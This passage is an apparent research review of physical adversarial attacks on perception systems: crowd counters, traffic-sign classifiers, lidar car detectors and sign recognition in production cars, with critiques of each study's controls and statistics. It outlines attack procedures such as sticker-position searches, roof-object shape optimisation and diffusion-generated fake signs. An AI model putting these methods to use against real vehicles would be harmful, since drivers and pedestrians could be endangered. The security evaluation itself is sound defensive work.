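| None | 110 | 121 | 117 |
| 20 × 20 pixels | 230 | 188 | 153 |
| 81 × 81 pixels | 318 | 282 | 253 |
| 163 × 163 pixels | 432 | 398 | 375 |

Ablation did better than adversarial training at every patch size, but with an 81-pixel patch its error was still more than twice the clean error. It also seems implausible that a model could count 433 people from 45 pixels almost as well as from the whole photograph. The researchers describe ablation as a step in training, so they may have tested the counters on complete images. If so, the guarantee would not apply to these figures.

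Liu and colleagues later attacked defended models with PAP. With an 81-pixel patch and full knowledge of the defended model, the errors were:

| Counter | No defence | Adversarial training | Randomised ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCNN | 909 | 1,581 | 249 |
| CSRNet | 568 | 536 | 621 |
| CAN | 513 | 428 | 700 |
| BL | 1,091 | 1,076 | 328 |
| DM-Count | 751 | 258 | 387 |

Each of the two defences made at least one counter worse. Training on PAP patches did have a side benefit on ordinary photographs. It cut the error of a DM-Count model trained on Part B from 1,094 to 718 on a different, much denser collection, perhaps because the model learned to ignore textures that merely resemble a crowd.

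#### Bounding the count

*Bound Tightening Network for Robust Crowd Counting* (Wu, 2024) offers a guarantee about the count itself. The method assumes that each pixel may change by up to $\varepsilon$ and calculates the lowest and highest values that every later part of the network could take. Suppose one unit computes $0.7x_1 - 0.2x_2$ from inputs of 0.5 and 0.3, each of which may change by 0.1. Its normal output is 0.29, its lowest is 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.20, and its highest is 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.38. Repeating this through all the layers gives limits on each cell of the density map, and adding those up gives limits on the count. Training then narrows the limits.

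For MCNN on Part A, with changes of up to 1 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, the method guaranteed an average error of no more than 157 people, compared with a limit of 2,968 for the normally trained model. With changes of up to 5, the limits were 327 with the method and 49,628 with normal training. The large figures are errors that the calculation could not rule out, not errors that any attack achieved. The method also made counts on clean images less accurate, raising the error from 110 to 121 on Part A and from 25 to 35 on Part B.

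A printed patch falls outside this guarantee because it can turn a pixel from black to white, a change of 255, although it affects only a small part of the image. *PBCAT* (Li, 2025) likewise argues that adversarial training against faint changes to the whole image may work poorly against attacks that use real objects.

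## Can one sticker or object deceive road perception, and does it work on cars on sale?

Eykholt and colleagues designed each set of stickers for one type of road sign. An attacker who wanted to disrupt a whole district would prefer one sticker that works on every sign, or one object that hides any vehicle carrying it. Researchers have computed both but tested them only on stored images and simulated laser scans.

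Tests on cars on sale have used patterns made for a single type of sign. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide signs from four production cars with three published attacks. Only two of 30 combinations worked. A later attack, which makes a car report a sign that is not there, worked in 97% of drives on two commercial systems.

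### One position for three signs

Etim and Szefer (2025), in *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, looked for a position where the same black or white rectangle would mislead a classifier on any street sign. They digitally pasted the stickers onto one Google Street View image each of a Stop, a Yield and a Merge sign. They attacked LISA-CNN, the small classifier that Eykholt and colleagues had introduced for their own stickers. It has three convolutional layers followed by one fully connected layer, according to Pavlitska and colleagues.

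The attack uses no gradients, only the classifier's answers:

1. Outline each sign and keep the area that all three have in common, so that a sticker placed there fits on any of them.
2. Put the sticker at one position in this area on all three signs, and record the classifier's confidence in any wrong label.
3. Repeat this for every position and keep the one with the highest average confidence.

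Etim and Szefer ran the search for 100 combinations of width and height, each from 5% to 50% of the sign's size. They also tried pairs of stickers. The best single stickers gave these results:

| Sign | Confidence in the correct label, no sticker | Black sticker | White sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 85% | "Pedestrian crossing", 87% | "Speed limit 25", 38% |
| Yield | 89% | "Pedestrian crossing", 65% | Still read correctly |
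| Merge | 77% | "Pedestrian crossing", 88% | "Pedestrian crossing", 90% |

The percentages are the classifier's confidence on one image, not success rates. Pairs that included a black sticker also made the classifier misread all three signs, but with the best pair of white stickers it still read the Yield sign correctly. For most sizes of a single white sticker, the average confidence in a wrong label was about 32% or less. The average would be about 32% if the classifier misread only the Merge sign, with 95% confidence, and the other two signs counted as zero.

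Etim and Szefer chose the sticker positions using the same three images they used to report the results. A search over many sizes and positions could easily find a combination that happens to work on those three. They point out that the classifier's training data contained no Street View images. This shows that the classifier can recognise signs in unfamiliar photographs, but it does not test the sticker on unfamiliar signs. To show that the position is universal, they would have had to try it on other photographs of these signs, or on some of the other 44 kinds of sign in the classifier's source dataset.

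### Would any sticker of that size do?

The best black sticker measured 40% by 50% of the sign, so it covered a fifth of the sign's bounding box. A triangle or a diamond fills only half of its box, so the sticker would hide about two-fifths of a Yield or Merge sign. No rectangle that fits inside either shape can hide more than half of it.

A plain rectangle has no computed pattern, so the attacker computes only its size, colour and position. Etim and Szefer don't report testing the same sticker at random positions, which would be the natural control. They did find that larger black stickers generally produced higher confidence in wrong labels, which they attribute to the stickers hiding more of the sign. But coverage doesn't fully explain the effect, because at 40% by 50% the best white sticker averaged only 23%, compared with 80% for the black one.

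*Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025), also by Etim and Szefer, suggests that this classifier performs badly with large obstructions in general. They pasted each of nine computer-generated snowballs onto each of five signs, again after searching for the best position on each. The classifier misread 43 of the 45 combinations. It labelled the Merge sign "pedestrian crossing" with more than 96% confidence whichever snowball was on it, the same wrong label it gave for black and white rectangles.

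Computed patterns may also work partly by covering what is underneath. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Outline of Deception* that effective patches typically cover the numbers, text or symbols on a sign. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), four ordinary classifiers were correct in only 6 of 16 photographs when printed bars covered about 19% of a real speed-limit sign. Testing blank bars of the same size would show how much of this was due to the pattern. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes controls of this kind, comparing the computed patch with grey, white and random-noise patches.

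### One object for many roofs

There is better evidence for vehicles that one perturbation can work across many objects. In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020), Tu, Ren and colleagues designed a single object that sits on a car's roof like luggage and hides the car from a lidar detector. They computed its shape from 6,864 cars in a public collection of lidar scans and tested it on 6,544 others.

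The calculation starts with a sphere made of small triangles and gradually deforms it:

1. Fit a model of a car to the recorded laser points, to find the roof.
2. Put the object there, work out where the lidar's beams would hit it, and add those points to the scan.
3. Run the detector and collect every box that it proposes around the car.
4. Change the shape so that the detector becomes less confident in those boxes, and repeat with other cars.

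For a car whose true box is $b^*$, the quantity to minimise is

$$L = \sum_b -\mathrm{IoU}(b^*, b)\,\ln(1-s_b)$$

plus a penalty for jagged surfaces. Here $s_b$ is the detector's confidence in box $b$, and IoU is the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box with an IoU of 0.8 adds 1.84 to the sum if the detector's confidence is 0.9, but only 0.08 if it is 0.1. The sum includes every box that overlaps the car appreciably, because a single surviving box would reveal it.

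Some detectors sort the laser points into cells in a way that blocks the gradient. For these, Tu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of 16 candidate shapes, creates new ones by combining old ones with random changes, and needs only the detector's outputs. The table gives the share of previously detected cars that each detector missed once the object was on the roof:

| Shape computed on | PIXOR | PIXOR (density version) | PointRCNN | PointPillar |
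|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIXOR | 77% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| PIXOR (density version) | 66% | 81% | 20% | 8% |
| PointRCNN | 33% | 34% | 32% | 21% |
| PointPillar | 55% | 38% | 28% | 58% |

The 80% success rate in the paper's abstract therefore applies to one family of detectors. Even between two copies of PIXOR trained from different random starting points, the transferred attack succeeded only 54% of the time in one direction and 74% in the other. PointRCNN was least affected, and hardly ever missed cars close to the sensor, which are the ones a self-driving vehicle most needs to detect. Nearby cars reflect many laser points, and PointRCNN proposes a box for each point, so there are too many boxes to suppress.

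The headline figures also define "missed" loosely. They count a car as missed if no predicted box overlaps it with an IoU above 0.7, so a box in nearly the right place can count as a miss even though the vehicle would still detect something there.

Unlike the sticker study, this one has controls. The original sphere, which was as large as the final object, had little effect. Ordinary furniture had more: an unmodified couch hid 23% of cars from PIXOR, and moving the points on its surface by up to 3 cm raised this to 69%. The rate rose from 27% to 60% for a canoe and from 14% to 23% for a chair. Much of the success therefore comes from the computed shape, but an unusual load can hide a car even with no attacker. Training on random roof objects reduced the main attack's success from 77% to 14%, even after Tu and colleagues recomputed the shape against the retrained model. This training did not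 reduce accuracy on ordinary scans.

Tu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could 3D-print the object, but all their results come from simulated laser points. In the closest physical test, described in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), researchers 3D-printed a small object and drove a car with a lidar past it. The detection software missed the object in all 36 frames, whereas it found a plain box in 12 of 18. The object hid only itself, not a vehicle underneath it. *OBJVanish* (2025) found in simulation that varying a single object did not produce an attack that worked across lidar detectors, while combinations of several objects did better.

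### Thirty tests on production cars

An attacker cannot inspect the perception software of a car on sale, so a pattern computed on a research model has to transfer to it. Before Wang and colleagues, two published studies of attacks on signs had included a production car, one an unnamed model and the other a Tesla. Wang and colleagues tested four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, chosen from a list of five (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson). They do not say which four they tested or which result belongs to which car.

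They concentrated on hiding attacks, which make a real sign go undetected. They included every published sticker or poster attack of this kind that had already transferred between research models in physical tests:

- RP2, the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, in a version for detectors
- SIB, from a 2019 paper called *Seeing isn't Believing*
- FTE, from a 2022 paper called *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*

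None of the three teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original authors. On research models, their versions of RP2 and FTE came within three percentage points of the published success rates, and their version of SIB did better than the original.

The researchers computed each attack on two surrogates, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and for a 25 mph speed-limit sign. Car 1 reads only stop signs, Cars 3 and 4 read only speed limits, and Car 2 reads both. This gave five pairs of car and sign, each tested with six patterns, for 30 combinations. They drove each car towards the sign at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, three times per combination. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it.

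All the cars recognised the clean signs in every run. The attacks gave these results:

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Stop sign, Car 1 | Stop sign, Car 2 | Speed limit, Cars 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 6 |

Two combinations out of 30 is 6.67%, while the transfer rates in the original papers averaged 51.6%. The two percentages measure different things, since the papers generally counted video frames and Wang and colleagues counted combinations of attack, surrogate, sign and car. Even so, success on research models was a poor guide to success on these four cars. FTE had the highest transfer rate on research models and had worked on the unnamed production car, but it failed on all four. RP2 had the lowest rate, yet one of its patterns hid the stop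 sign from Car 2 in all three runs.

The two successes are still a security problem for owners of Car 2, and the researchers reported them to its manufacturer. They did not try blank stickers of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the computed patterns.

### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues noticed during testing that the displays did not follow the camera from moment to moment. The cars that read speed limits showed a new limit only when they were halfway past the sign, and Car 2 kept displaying a stop sign until it had passed the sign.

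To test whether the cars retained signs that were no longer visible, the researchers parked each one, held up a sign at the roadside for one or three seconds and then hid it. They waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds and drove past the spot. Cars 2, 3 and 4 retained the sign in every run, and Car 1 in none. Object tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next, usually keeps a lost object for at most three seconds. The three cars instead seemed to store the sign's location and discard it only after driving past. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation.

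A memory of this kind makes a hiding attack harder. If the stickers fail for one second during the approach, the car recognises the sign and keeps it in memory. An appearing attack, which makes a system report a sign that is not there, becomes easier because it has to work only once. Suppose a pattern always fails on the far half of the approach and always works on the near half. It scores 50% on the usual measure, which is the share of frames in which the attack works. On a car with a memory, it would always fail as a hiding attack and always succeed as an appearing attack.

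#### From single frames to a whole approach

Wang and colleagues turned this into a formula. Let $d$ be the distance over which the car can read a clean sign, $v$ the car's speed, and $t$ the shortest time in which it can memorise one. The approach then contains

$$m = \frac{d}{vt}$$

opportunities to memorise the sign. If the attack works at each opportunity with probability $x$, independently of the others, its chance of success over the whole approach is

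$$\text{hiding: } x^m \qquad\qquad \text{appearing: } 1-(1-x)^m$$

With $x = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, a hiding attack succeeds with probability 0.5⁵ = 0.031, or about 3%. An appearing attack fails only if it fails five times in a row, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.031 = 0.969, or about 97%. Averaging over frames would give both attacks a success rate of 50%. An appearing attack is always at least as likely to succeed as a hiding attack with the same $x$, because succeeding every time is one way of succeeding at least once.

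In practice, $x$ changes with distance. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the approach into $n$ stretches and measure the share of successful frames, $f_i$, in each:

$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,m/n} \qquad\qquad \text{SysAA} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-f_i)^{m/n}$$

SysHA is the score for hiding attacks and SysAA is the score for appearing attacks. SysHA is calculated by multiplication, so one very low factor pulls down the whole score, and a hiding attack is limited by the stretches of road where it works worst.

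The researchers then printed the patterns for stop signs and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. With the research model on which they had computed each attack, the hiding attacks scored as follows:

| Attack | Worst stretch | Average over frames | Whole approach (SysHA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 10.0%, at 5–10 m | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 56.6%, at 5–10 m | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 3.1%, at 15–20 m | 47.5% | 5.2% |

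RP2 worked in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres, but a car that keeps detected signs in memory would usually recognise the sign as it came closer. These are white-box results, so poor transfer does not explain the low scores.

The exact scores depend on how quickly a car memorises a sign. The experiments showed that one second is enough but did not test shorter times. Wang and colleagues averaged the score over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and over memorisation times from 0.05 seconds, or a single camera frame, to 1 second. If memorisation always takes one second, the formula gives RP2 about a 15% chance of hiding the sign, SIB 70% and FTE 7%, so RP2 and FTE still look weak but SIB does not.

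When the researchers tested the same attacks on six other research models, the success rate averaged 39.1% over frames, and SysHA was 12.6%. They consider the SysHA result consistent with the low success rate on production cars.

The appearing attacks did much better. SIB has a hiding version and an appearing version. On its own research model, the hiding version worked in about three times as many frames as the appearing version, but over a whole approach the hiding version scored 45.1% and the appearing version 87.6%. On the six other models, the hiding version scored 12.4% and the appearing version 64.2%.

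Some refinements also look unnecessary under the formula. The SIB paper proposed nesting one pattern inside another, so that the inner pattern works at close range and the outer one from further away. Nesting raised the average over frames for RP2's appearing attack from below 70% to above 80%, but it raised the score for the whole approach only from 98.2% to 100%.

### What memory does not explain

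Car 1 had no spatial memorisation, yet all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition failed in all three runs, so memorisation cannot explain those failures. Both successful attacks were on Car 2, which did have spatial memorisation. The simplest explanation for the failures on Car 1 is that patterns computed on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN did not transfer to its software, and the same may be true of the other cars. Wang and colleagues describe memorisation only as a potential major factor.

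The shortest wait in the memory test was 20 seconds, so Car 1 might still remember a sign for a few seconds, which would make a hiding attack harder. The success criterion may also have made the attack harder. If a stop sign that appeared briefly on the display counted as recognised, an attack on Car 1 had to work throughout the approach even if the car remembered nothing.

The formula also assumes that each opportunity is independent. Conditions tend to persist, because the printed colours, the light and the car's software are the same at 12 metres as at 10. In the extreme case, an attack works either for the whole approach or not at all. With $x = 0.5$, hiding and appearing attacks would then both succeed half the time, instead of 3% and 97%. The production cars gave the same result in all three runs of every combination, which fits persistent causes better than independent chances.

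Driving at 5 mph probably made the hiding attacks less likely to succeed. If memorising a sign takes one second, a car has about 13 chances to do so over the last 30 metres at 5 mph, but fewer than three at 25 mph. By the same formula, an attack that works 90% of the time at each chance would keep the sign hidden for the whole approach 24% of the time at 5 mph and 75% of the time at 25 mph. Some patterns that failed in the car park might therefore succeed on a real road, although motion blur could weaken them.

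The researchers ran each combination only three times, and an attack that works 63% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of failing all three. But all 84 runs of the 28 unsuccessful combinations failed, so it is very unlikely that many of them work that often. The researchers tested only on sunny afternoons, to keep the light constant, so the results do not cover rain, dusk or headlights.

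Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That figure includes all five brands on their list, although they tested only four. If the untested brand is Toyota, by far the largest of the five, the share falls to about 19%. The estimate also assumes that every model of a brand recognises signs in the same way.

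### Fake signs on production cars

Wang and colleagues predicted that appearing attacks would be easier, but they based this on research models and a formula and did not try such attacks on the cars. A team that includes two of the same researchers has since tested one. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make posters that a car detects as a road sign but most people do not.

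The generator turns random noise into a picture that matches a written description. The attack, called DiffSign, adjusts the starting noise to make a surrogate detector, YOLOv5, report the chosen sign. It also tries to make the picture match a description without the sign's own wording, such as a ghost where the word "STOP" would be. The generator has learned little about some signs, such as Chinese speed limits, so for these the attacker starts with a picture of a real sign and replaces its content. In digital tests with speed-limit signs, this raised the success rate from 14.6% to 82.5%.

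Ma and colleagues tested the attack on two production cars with commercial systems from leading brands, which they do not name. They tried to make one car display a 5 km/h speed limit and the other a "children crossing" sign. On a sunny afternoon they drove each car past the poster ten times per scenario, with the poster either straight ahead or to one side, while someone in the back seat watched the display. Between runs they moved the car away and made sure its system no longer retained the sign. The attack succeeded in 97% of the drives, or about 39 out of 40 if there were four scenarios.

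The difference from 6.67% is large and in the direction expected from spatial memorisation. But the two tests differed not only in the aim of the attack but also in the patterns, most of the signs and perhaps the cars. DiffSign also transferred well in digital tests, where memory played no part. It worked in 83% of cases on average across eight research models, compared with 17% for SIB's appearing attack. Testing hiding and appearing attacks on the same production cars would show how much of the difference is due to memory.

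It is also unclear how much of the posters' effect comes from their resemblance to real signs. Ma and colleagues found that research detectors rely heavily on a sign's shape and colour, which the posters can keep, whereas people rely mainly on the text. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. Resemblance alone did not fool YOLOv5, however, as the success rate in digital tests fell below 1% when the researchers left out the part of the calculation that targets the detector. They did not drive the production cars past posters made without that part, which would be the equivalent of a blank sticker.

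Both studies of production cars measured success by a change on a display, and neither tested whether the car would brake. A single detection may be enough to put a sign on a display, but simulations suggest that the car brakes only if it detects the sign early enough to react. When Ma and colleagues tested the stop-sign version of DiffSign in a driving simulator, the car stopped in all ten runs. It stopped in none of the runs with SIB's fake sign, which the detector recognised only at short range, too late to affect the car's decisions.

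Other researchers have also found that fooling a detector does not always change how the car drives. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians carried patches that made a car's detector report stop signs, and in several tests the car did not stop even though the detector often reported them. Attacks that hide objects from the detector can fail in a similar way. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time had no effect on a complete driving system with tracking, planning and control.

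## How much of a digital attack's effect remains in physical tests?

Few researchers have measured the same attack both on stored images and with real objects. In their results, the loss of effect in physical tests ranges from almost none to all of it. Some of this spread probably reflects real differences between attacks, but much of it comes from what the researchers measured and how many trials they ran.

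In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) attacked a detector that finds cars in aerial images. They compared a printed pattern on the car's roof with printed strips laid around the car. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* describes a similar test on die-cast model cars, photographed from distances that make them look as large as real cars seen from a drone. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) tried to hide life-sized cardboard cut-outs of people from a detector by showing patterns on a screen in front of them.

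*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* describes AdvAD, an attack that computes one pattern using two detectors at once. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) attached printed patches to seven objects, including three road signs, and compared photographs with computer renderings from the same camera positions.

The table gives each study's own measure. Average precision is a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones.

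| Study | Target | Physical trials | Conditions varied | Digital result | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woo and Lee, roof pattern | Aerial car detector (YOLOv3) | Three cars; 7,351 video frames, including those for the strips | Car, site, light, motion | Confidence down 73% | Down 66–80% on a street, 25–79% in a car park |
| Woo and Lee, strips | Same detector | Two of these cars, parked in sunlight | Car | Confidence down 86% | Down 25% and 57% |
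| Decal study | Aerial car detector (RetinaNet) | 21 pairs of photographs, two model cars | Car, light, apparent height | 12.1% success | 0% success, upper bound 13.3% |
| Bagley and colleagues | Person detector (YOLOv2) | Six cut-outs, number of frames not given | Distance (2–9 m), angle | Average precision 16–22, against 92 with random noise | Graphs of confidence only |
| AdvAD | Three general detectors | Not given | View, light, background | Average precision 28, against 50–56 with plain or noise patches | Pictures only |
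| Yuan and Zhang | Image classifier | About 2,100 photographs, seven objects | Distance, angle | 52% success as a flat overlay, 46% in a 3D rendering | 45% success |

### When the stronger digital attack does worse

The strips were Woo and Lee's most effective design on stored images, but the roof pattern worked better in the street. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, which small placement errors and changes of view disturb, whereas the roof pattern moves with the car.

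Woo and Lee found a large gap between digital and physical effectiveness, according to the decal study. The strips show such a gap, but the roof pattern lowered the detector's confidence about as much on the street as on stored images.

The two percentages are not strictly comparable. For the digital test, Woo and Lee calculated the percentage drop for each detection and averaged the drops. For the physical test, they divided the average confidence with the pattern by the average without it. Suppose the pattern lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.09 for one car and from 0.5 to 0.4 for another. The drops are 90% and 20%, which average 55%. But the average confidence falls from 0.7 to 0.245, a drop of 65%. The table of physical results also carries a citation to a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the measurements may not be Woo and Lee's own.

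### Drawn signs and photographed signs

An attack can lose much of its effect before anyone prints it, simply because the digital test becomes more realistic. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, measured this with 14,651 road signs in street photographs from around the world. For each sign, they worked out how a flat patch would look at that angle and in that light. They modelled the light with two numbers per sign:

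$$P' = \alpha P + \beta$$

Here $P$ is the brightness of a point on the patch, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and $P'$ is its brightness in the photograph. On a shaded sign with $\alpha$ = 0.4 and $\beta$ = 0.1, white becomes 0.5 and black becomes 0.1, so the patch keeps 40% of its contrast.

The attacker knew the detector and computed one patch for each type of sign, which had to work on every photograph of that type. Hingun and colleagues compared the results with a common simpler test, in which they pasted a clean drawing of a sign onto random backgrounds. The table shows how often the patch made a detector miss or mislabel a sign that it had recognised before:

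| Detector | 10 × 10 inch patch, drawn signs | Same patch, photographed signs | Two 10 × 20 inch patches, drawn signs | Same patches, photographed signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73% | 39% | 99.6% | 82% |
| YOLOF | 89% | 39% | 100% | 86% |
| DINO | 57% | 28% | 96% | 84% |

The simpler test also failed to predict which types of sign were easiest to attack. Light had a larger effect than angle, and leaving out the adjustment for light raised the success rate by 23 percentage points on YOLOF and by 14 on Faster R-CNN.

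Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches may be less of a threat than people had believed. Their figures support this for small patches but much less for large ones. The large patches were about the size of the stickers in earlier physical studies and still worked on more than 80% of signs.

REAP is a digital benchmark. The researchers photographed 44 pairs of real signs, with and without a printed patch, but used the photographs to check the position and colour of their simulated patches. They did not report how often the printed patches fooled a detector.

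### One patch, thousands of views

A photograph records one combination of distance, angle, light and background. If a patch works in one photograph and fails in another, several of these have usually changed at once. Yuan and Zhang separate them by keeping the patch fixed in a 3D copy of a real scene and moving a virtual camera:

1. Photograph the object from many directions without a patch, and build a 3D model from the photographs. The model consists of many small coloured blobs, which software can draw from any camera position.
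2. Choose one view and compute a patch for it.
3. Attach the patch to the object's surface in the model, without changing the rest of the scene.
4. Render the scene from new positions, with and without the patch, and record where the attack succeeds.

They call the set of conditions in which the attack succeeds its operational envelope. For each scene, they vary nine settings, such as distance, angle and zoom, one at a time. With 91 values per setting and three slightly different versions of each, this gives 2,457 views. It would be difficult to take that many photographs of a sign beside a busy road. The renderings without the patch show how often the model would have failed without the attack.

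To check the method, they printed the patches, attached them to the real objects and took about 305 photographs of each. The attack succeeded if a classifier gave the attacker's chosen label. The table compares the photographs with the 3D renderings and with a simpler method that pastes a flat, transformed patch onto the image:

| Distance | Angle from head-on | Photographs | Flat overlay | 3D rendering |
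|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 63% | 50% | 59% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30% | 58% | 32% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 60% | 0% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 61% | 44% | 64% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49% | 47% | 53% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 67% | 56% | 62% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 25% | 14% | 42% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20% | 8% | 35% |
| All photographs | | 45% | 52% | 46% |

A test using only a few close photographs from the front would have given a success rate of about 60%. From the side at the same distance, the patch almost never worked, and the flat overlay showed no sign of this failure. The overall rates for the overlay and the photographs differ by only about six percentage points because large errors in opposite directions partly cancel out.

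The 3D method also looks more accurate than it is because some of its errors cancel out. Yuan and Zhang report 99.3% consistency with the photographs, but this means only that the overall success rates differ by 0.7 points. Beyond 3 metres, the renderings overstate the success rate by 15 to 17 points. The comparison also uses rates for groups of photographs, so it does not show whether the attack succeeds in the same individual views. The success rate from the side is high at 1 to 3 metres but almost zero closer up, which suggests that the groups contain different mixes of objects.

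Yuan and Zhang then rendered 59 scenes of single objects and 28 driving scenes with road signs. Success was usually highest near the view they had computed the patch for. In the driving scenes, success fell faster when the camera moved in one direction than in the other, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side only. The two detectors they tested also failed in different parts of the approach. However, signs in driving footage are usually much more than 3 metres away, where the renderings were least accurate, and they did not test printed patches in those scenes.

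### No success in 21 trials

The physical test of the decal used 24 pairs of photographs of two model cars. Each pair was taken from one camera position, with and without the decal. In 21 pairs, the camera's apparent height was within the simulated range of about 19 to 63 metres, and the detector found the car in both photographs of all 21. In simulated views from nearly overhead, the decal had succeeded 12.1% of the time.

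This looks like a failure to survive printing, but 21 trials are too few to establish that. If the decal works with probability $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance that all $n$ trials fail is $(1-p)^n$. The upper confidence bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance is exactly 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For $n$ = 21, the bound is 0.133. If the true physical rate were the simulated 12.1%, there would be a 6.7% chance of 21 failures in a row (0.879²¹ = 0.067). The physical result is therefore compatible with both the simulated rate and a rate of zero, so it doesn't establish whether the physical and simulated rates differ.

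The bound shrinks as failures accumulate:

| Trials, all unsuccessful | Upper 95% bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 21 | 13.3% |
| 24 | 11.7% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

With more than about 20 trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer, so halving the bound takes about twice as many trials.

By this formula, three more failures would have ruled out the simulated rate. But the formula assumes independent trials, and the 21 pairs came from only seven camera poses. If pairs from the same pose always gave the same result, the sample would amount to seven trials and the bound would be 35%. The researchers estimate that settling the question would take about 100 pairs.

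The decal succeeded once, in a photograph that was not among the 21 trials. Three pairs had an apparent height below the simulated range. The detector found the unmarked car in two of them and missed the car with the decal in one of those two. The researchers excluded all three pairs because of their height, not their outcome. In simulation, the attack was also most effective from low viewpoints. Including these pairs would have given one success in 23 trials and an upper bound of about 19%.

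The bound applies to model cars photographed indoors and on a driveway. The researchers also tested the decal on a pickup's cargo bed, although they had designed it for a roof. They warn against using the result as evidence about full-size vehicles outdoors.

### Four separate losses

Papers often report a single drop in an attack's effect between digital and physical tests, but that drop can combine several losses. An attacker may be able to reduce one of these losses without affecting the others.

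**From computed image to print.** Measuring the loss from printing requires the same view and the same model, with only the medium changed. The close, head-on photographs by Yuan and Zhang come nearest to this comparison. The printed patches worked 63% of the time and the rendered ones 59%, so printing caused no visible loss. Printed and rendered results differed more beyond 3 metres, but this could come from the ink and camera or from errors in the 3D model. Bagley and colleagues used a screen so that they could change patterns without moving anything, and their test therefore does not measure printing loss.

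Designing a pattern for printing can also weaken it even before it is printed. In one simulated comparison from the decal study, requiring a pattern to be smooth, use printable colours and resemble an ordinary cargo marking reduced its success rate from 4.2% to 0.1%.

**From one view to many.** The decal researchers also attacked a segmentation model, which labels every pixel, on 24 simulated images. When they computed a separate pattern for each image, the attack succeeded on all 24. A single decal for all vehicles and views succeeded on 58.3% of the images without printing constraints and 41.7% with them. Most of the loss therefore comes from using one decal for all vehicles and views.

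The effect can also weaken with distance. In simulated views from nearly overhead, the decal's success rate fell from 69% at distances under 30 metres to 4% beyond 50 metres. Methods that average over simulated views can reduce this loss, but only for the views they include. When calculating their road-sign patches, for example, Ji and colleagues varied the patch size by only 10% either way, but a sign's apparent size quadruples as a car approaches from 40 metres to 10 metres.

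An attack can lose much of its effect on detectors other than the one used to compute it. In digital tests, the better of Bagley and colleagues' two main patterns reduced average precision to 16 on the detector used to compute it, but only to 71 on Faster R-CNN and 78 on the largest version of YOLOv5. The researchers also tried other detectors in physical tests but wrote that the results "were not good enough to be reported". AdvAD lost less of its effect in its digital test, with scores of 24 and 29 on the two detectors used to compute it and 32 on a third. This loss may explain many of the failed attempts to hide signs from cars on sale, whose software an attacker cannot inspect.

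None of these studies measured how much of an attack's effect is lost between a model's output and the system's action. Yuan and Zhang point out that they tested classifiers and detectors, not complete driving systems that also use lidar or radar. A car that stores the signs it has detected can ignore a later failure to detect one, so a high physical success rate on single frames does not show that the car would behave differently.

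The losses can add up quickly. If an attack kept 60% of its success at each of the four steps, about 13% would remain at the end (0.6⁴ = 0.13), but a paper that tested only one step would report 60%. This is a rough guide because the steps are not independent. For example, a coarse pattern that survives printing may also survive distance.

### What counts as a success

A detection threshold can make a small effect look larger than a big one. In the decal study, a car counted as detected if the detector's confidence was at least 0.5. In its one success, the decal lowered the confidence from 0.57 to 0.36. A fall from 0.95 to 0.55 would be almost twice as large but would count as a failure.

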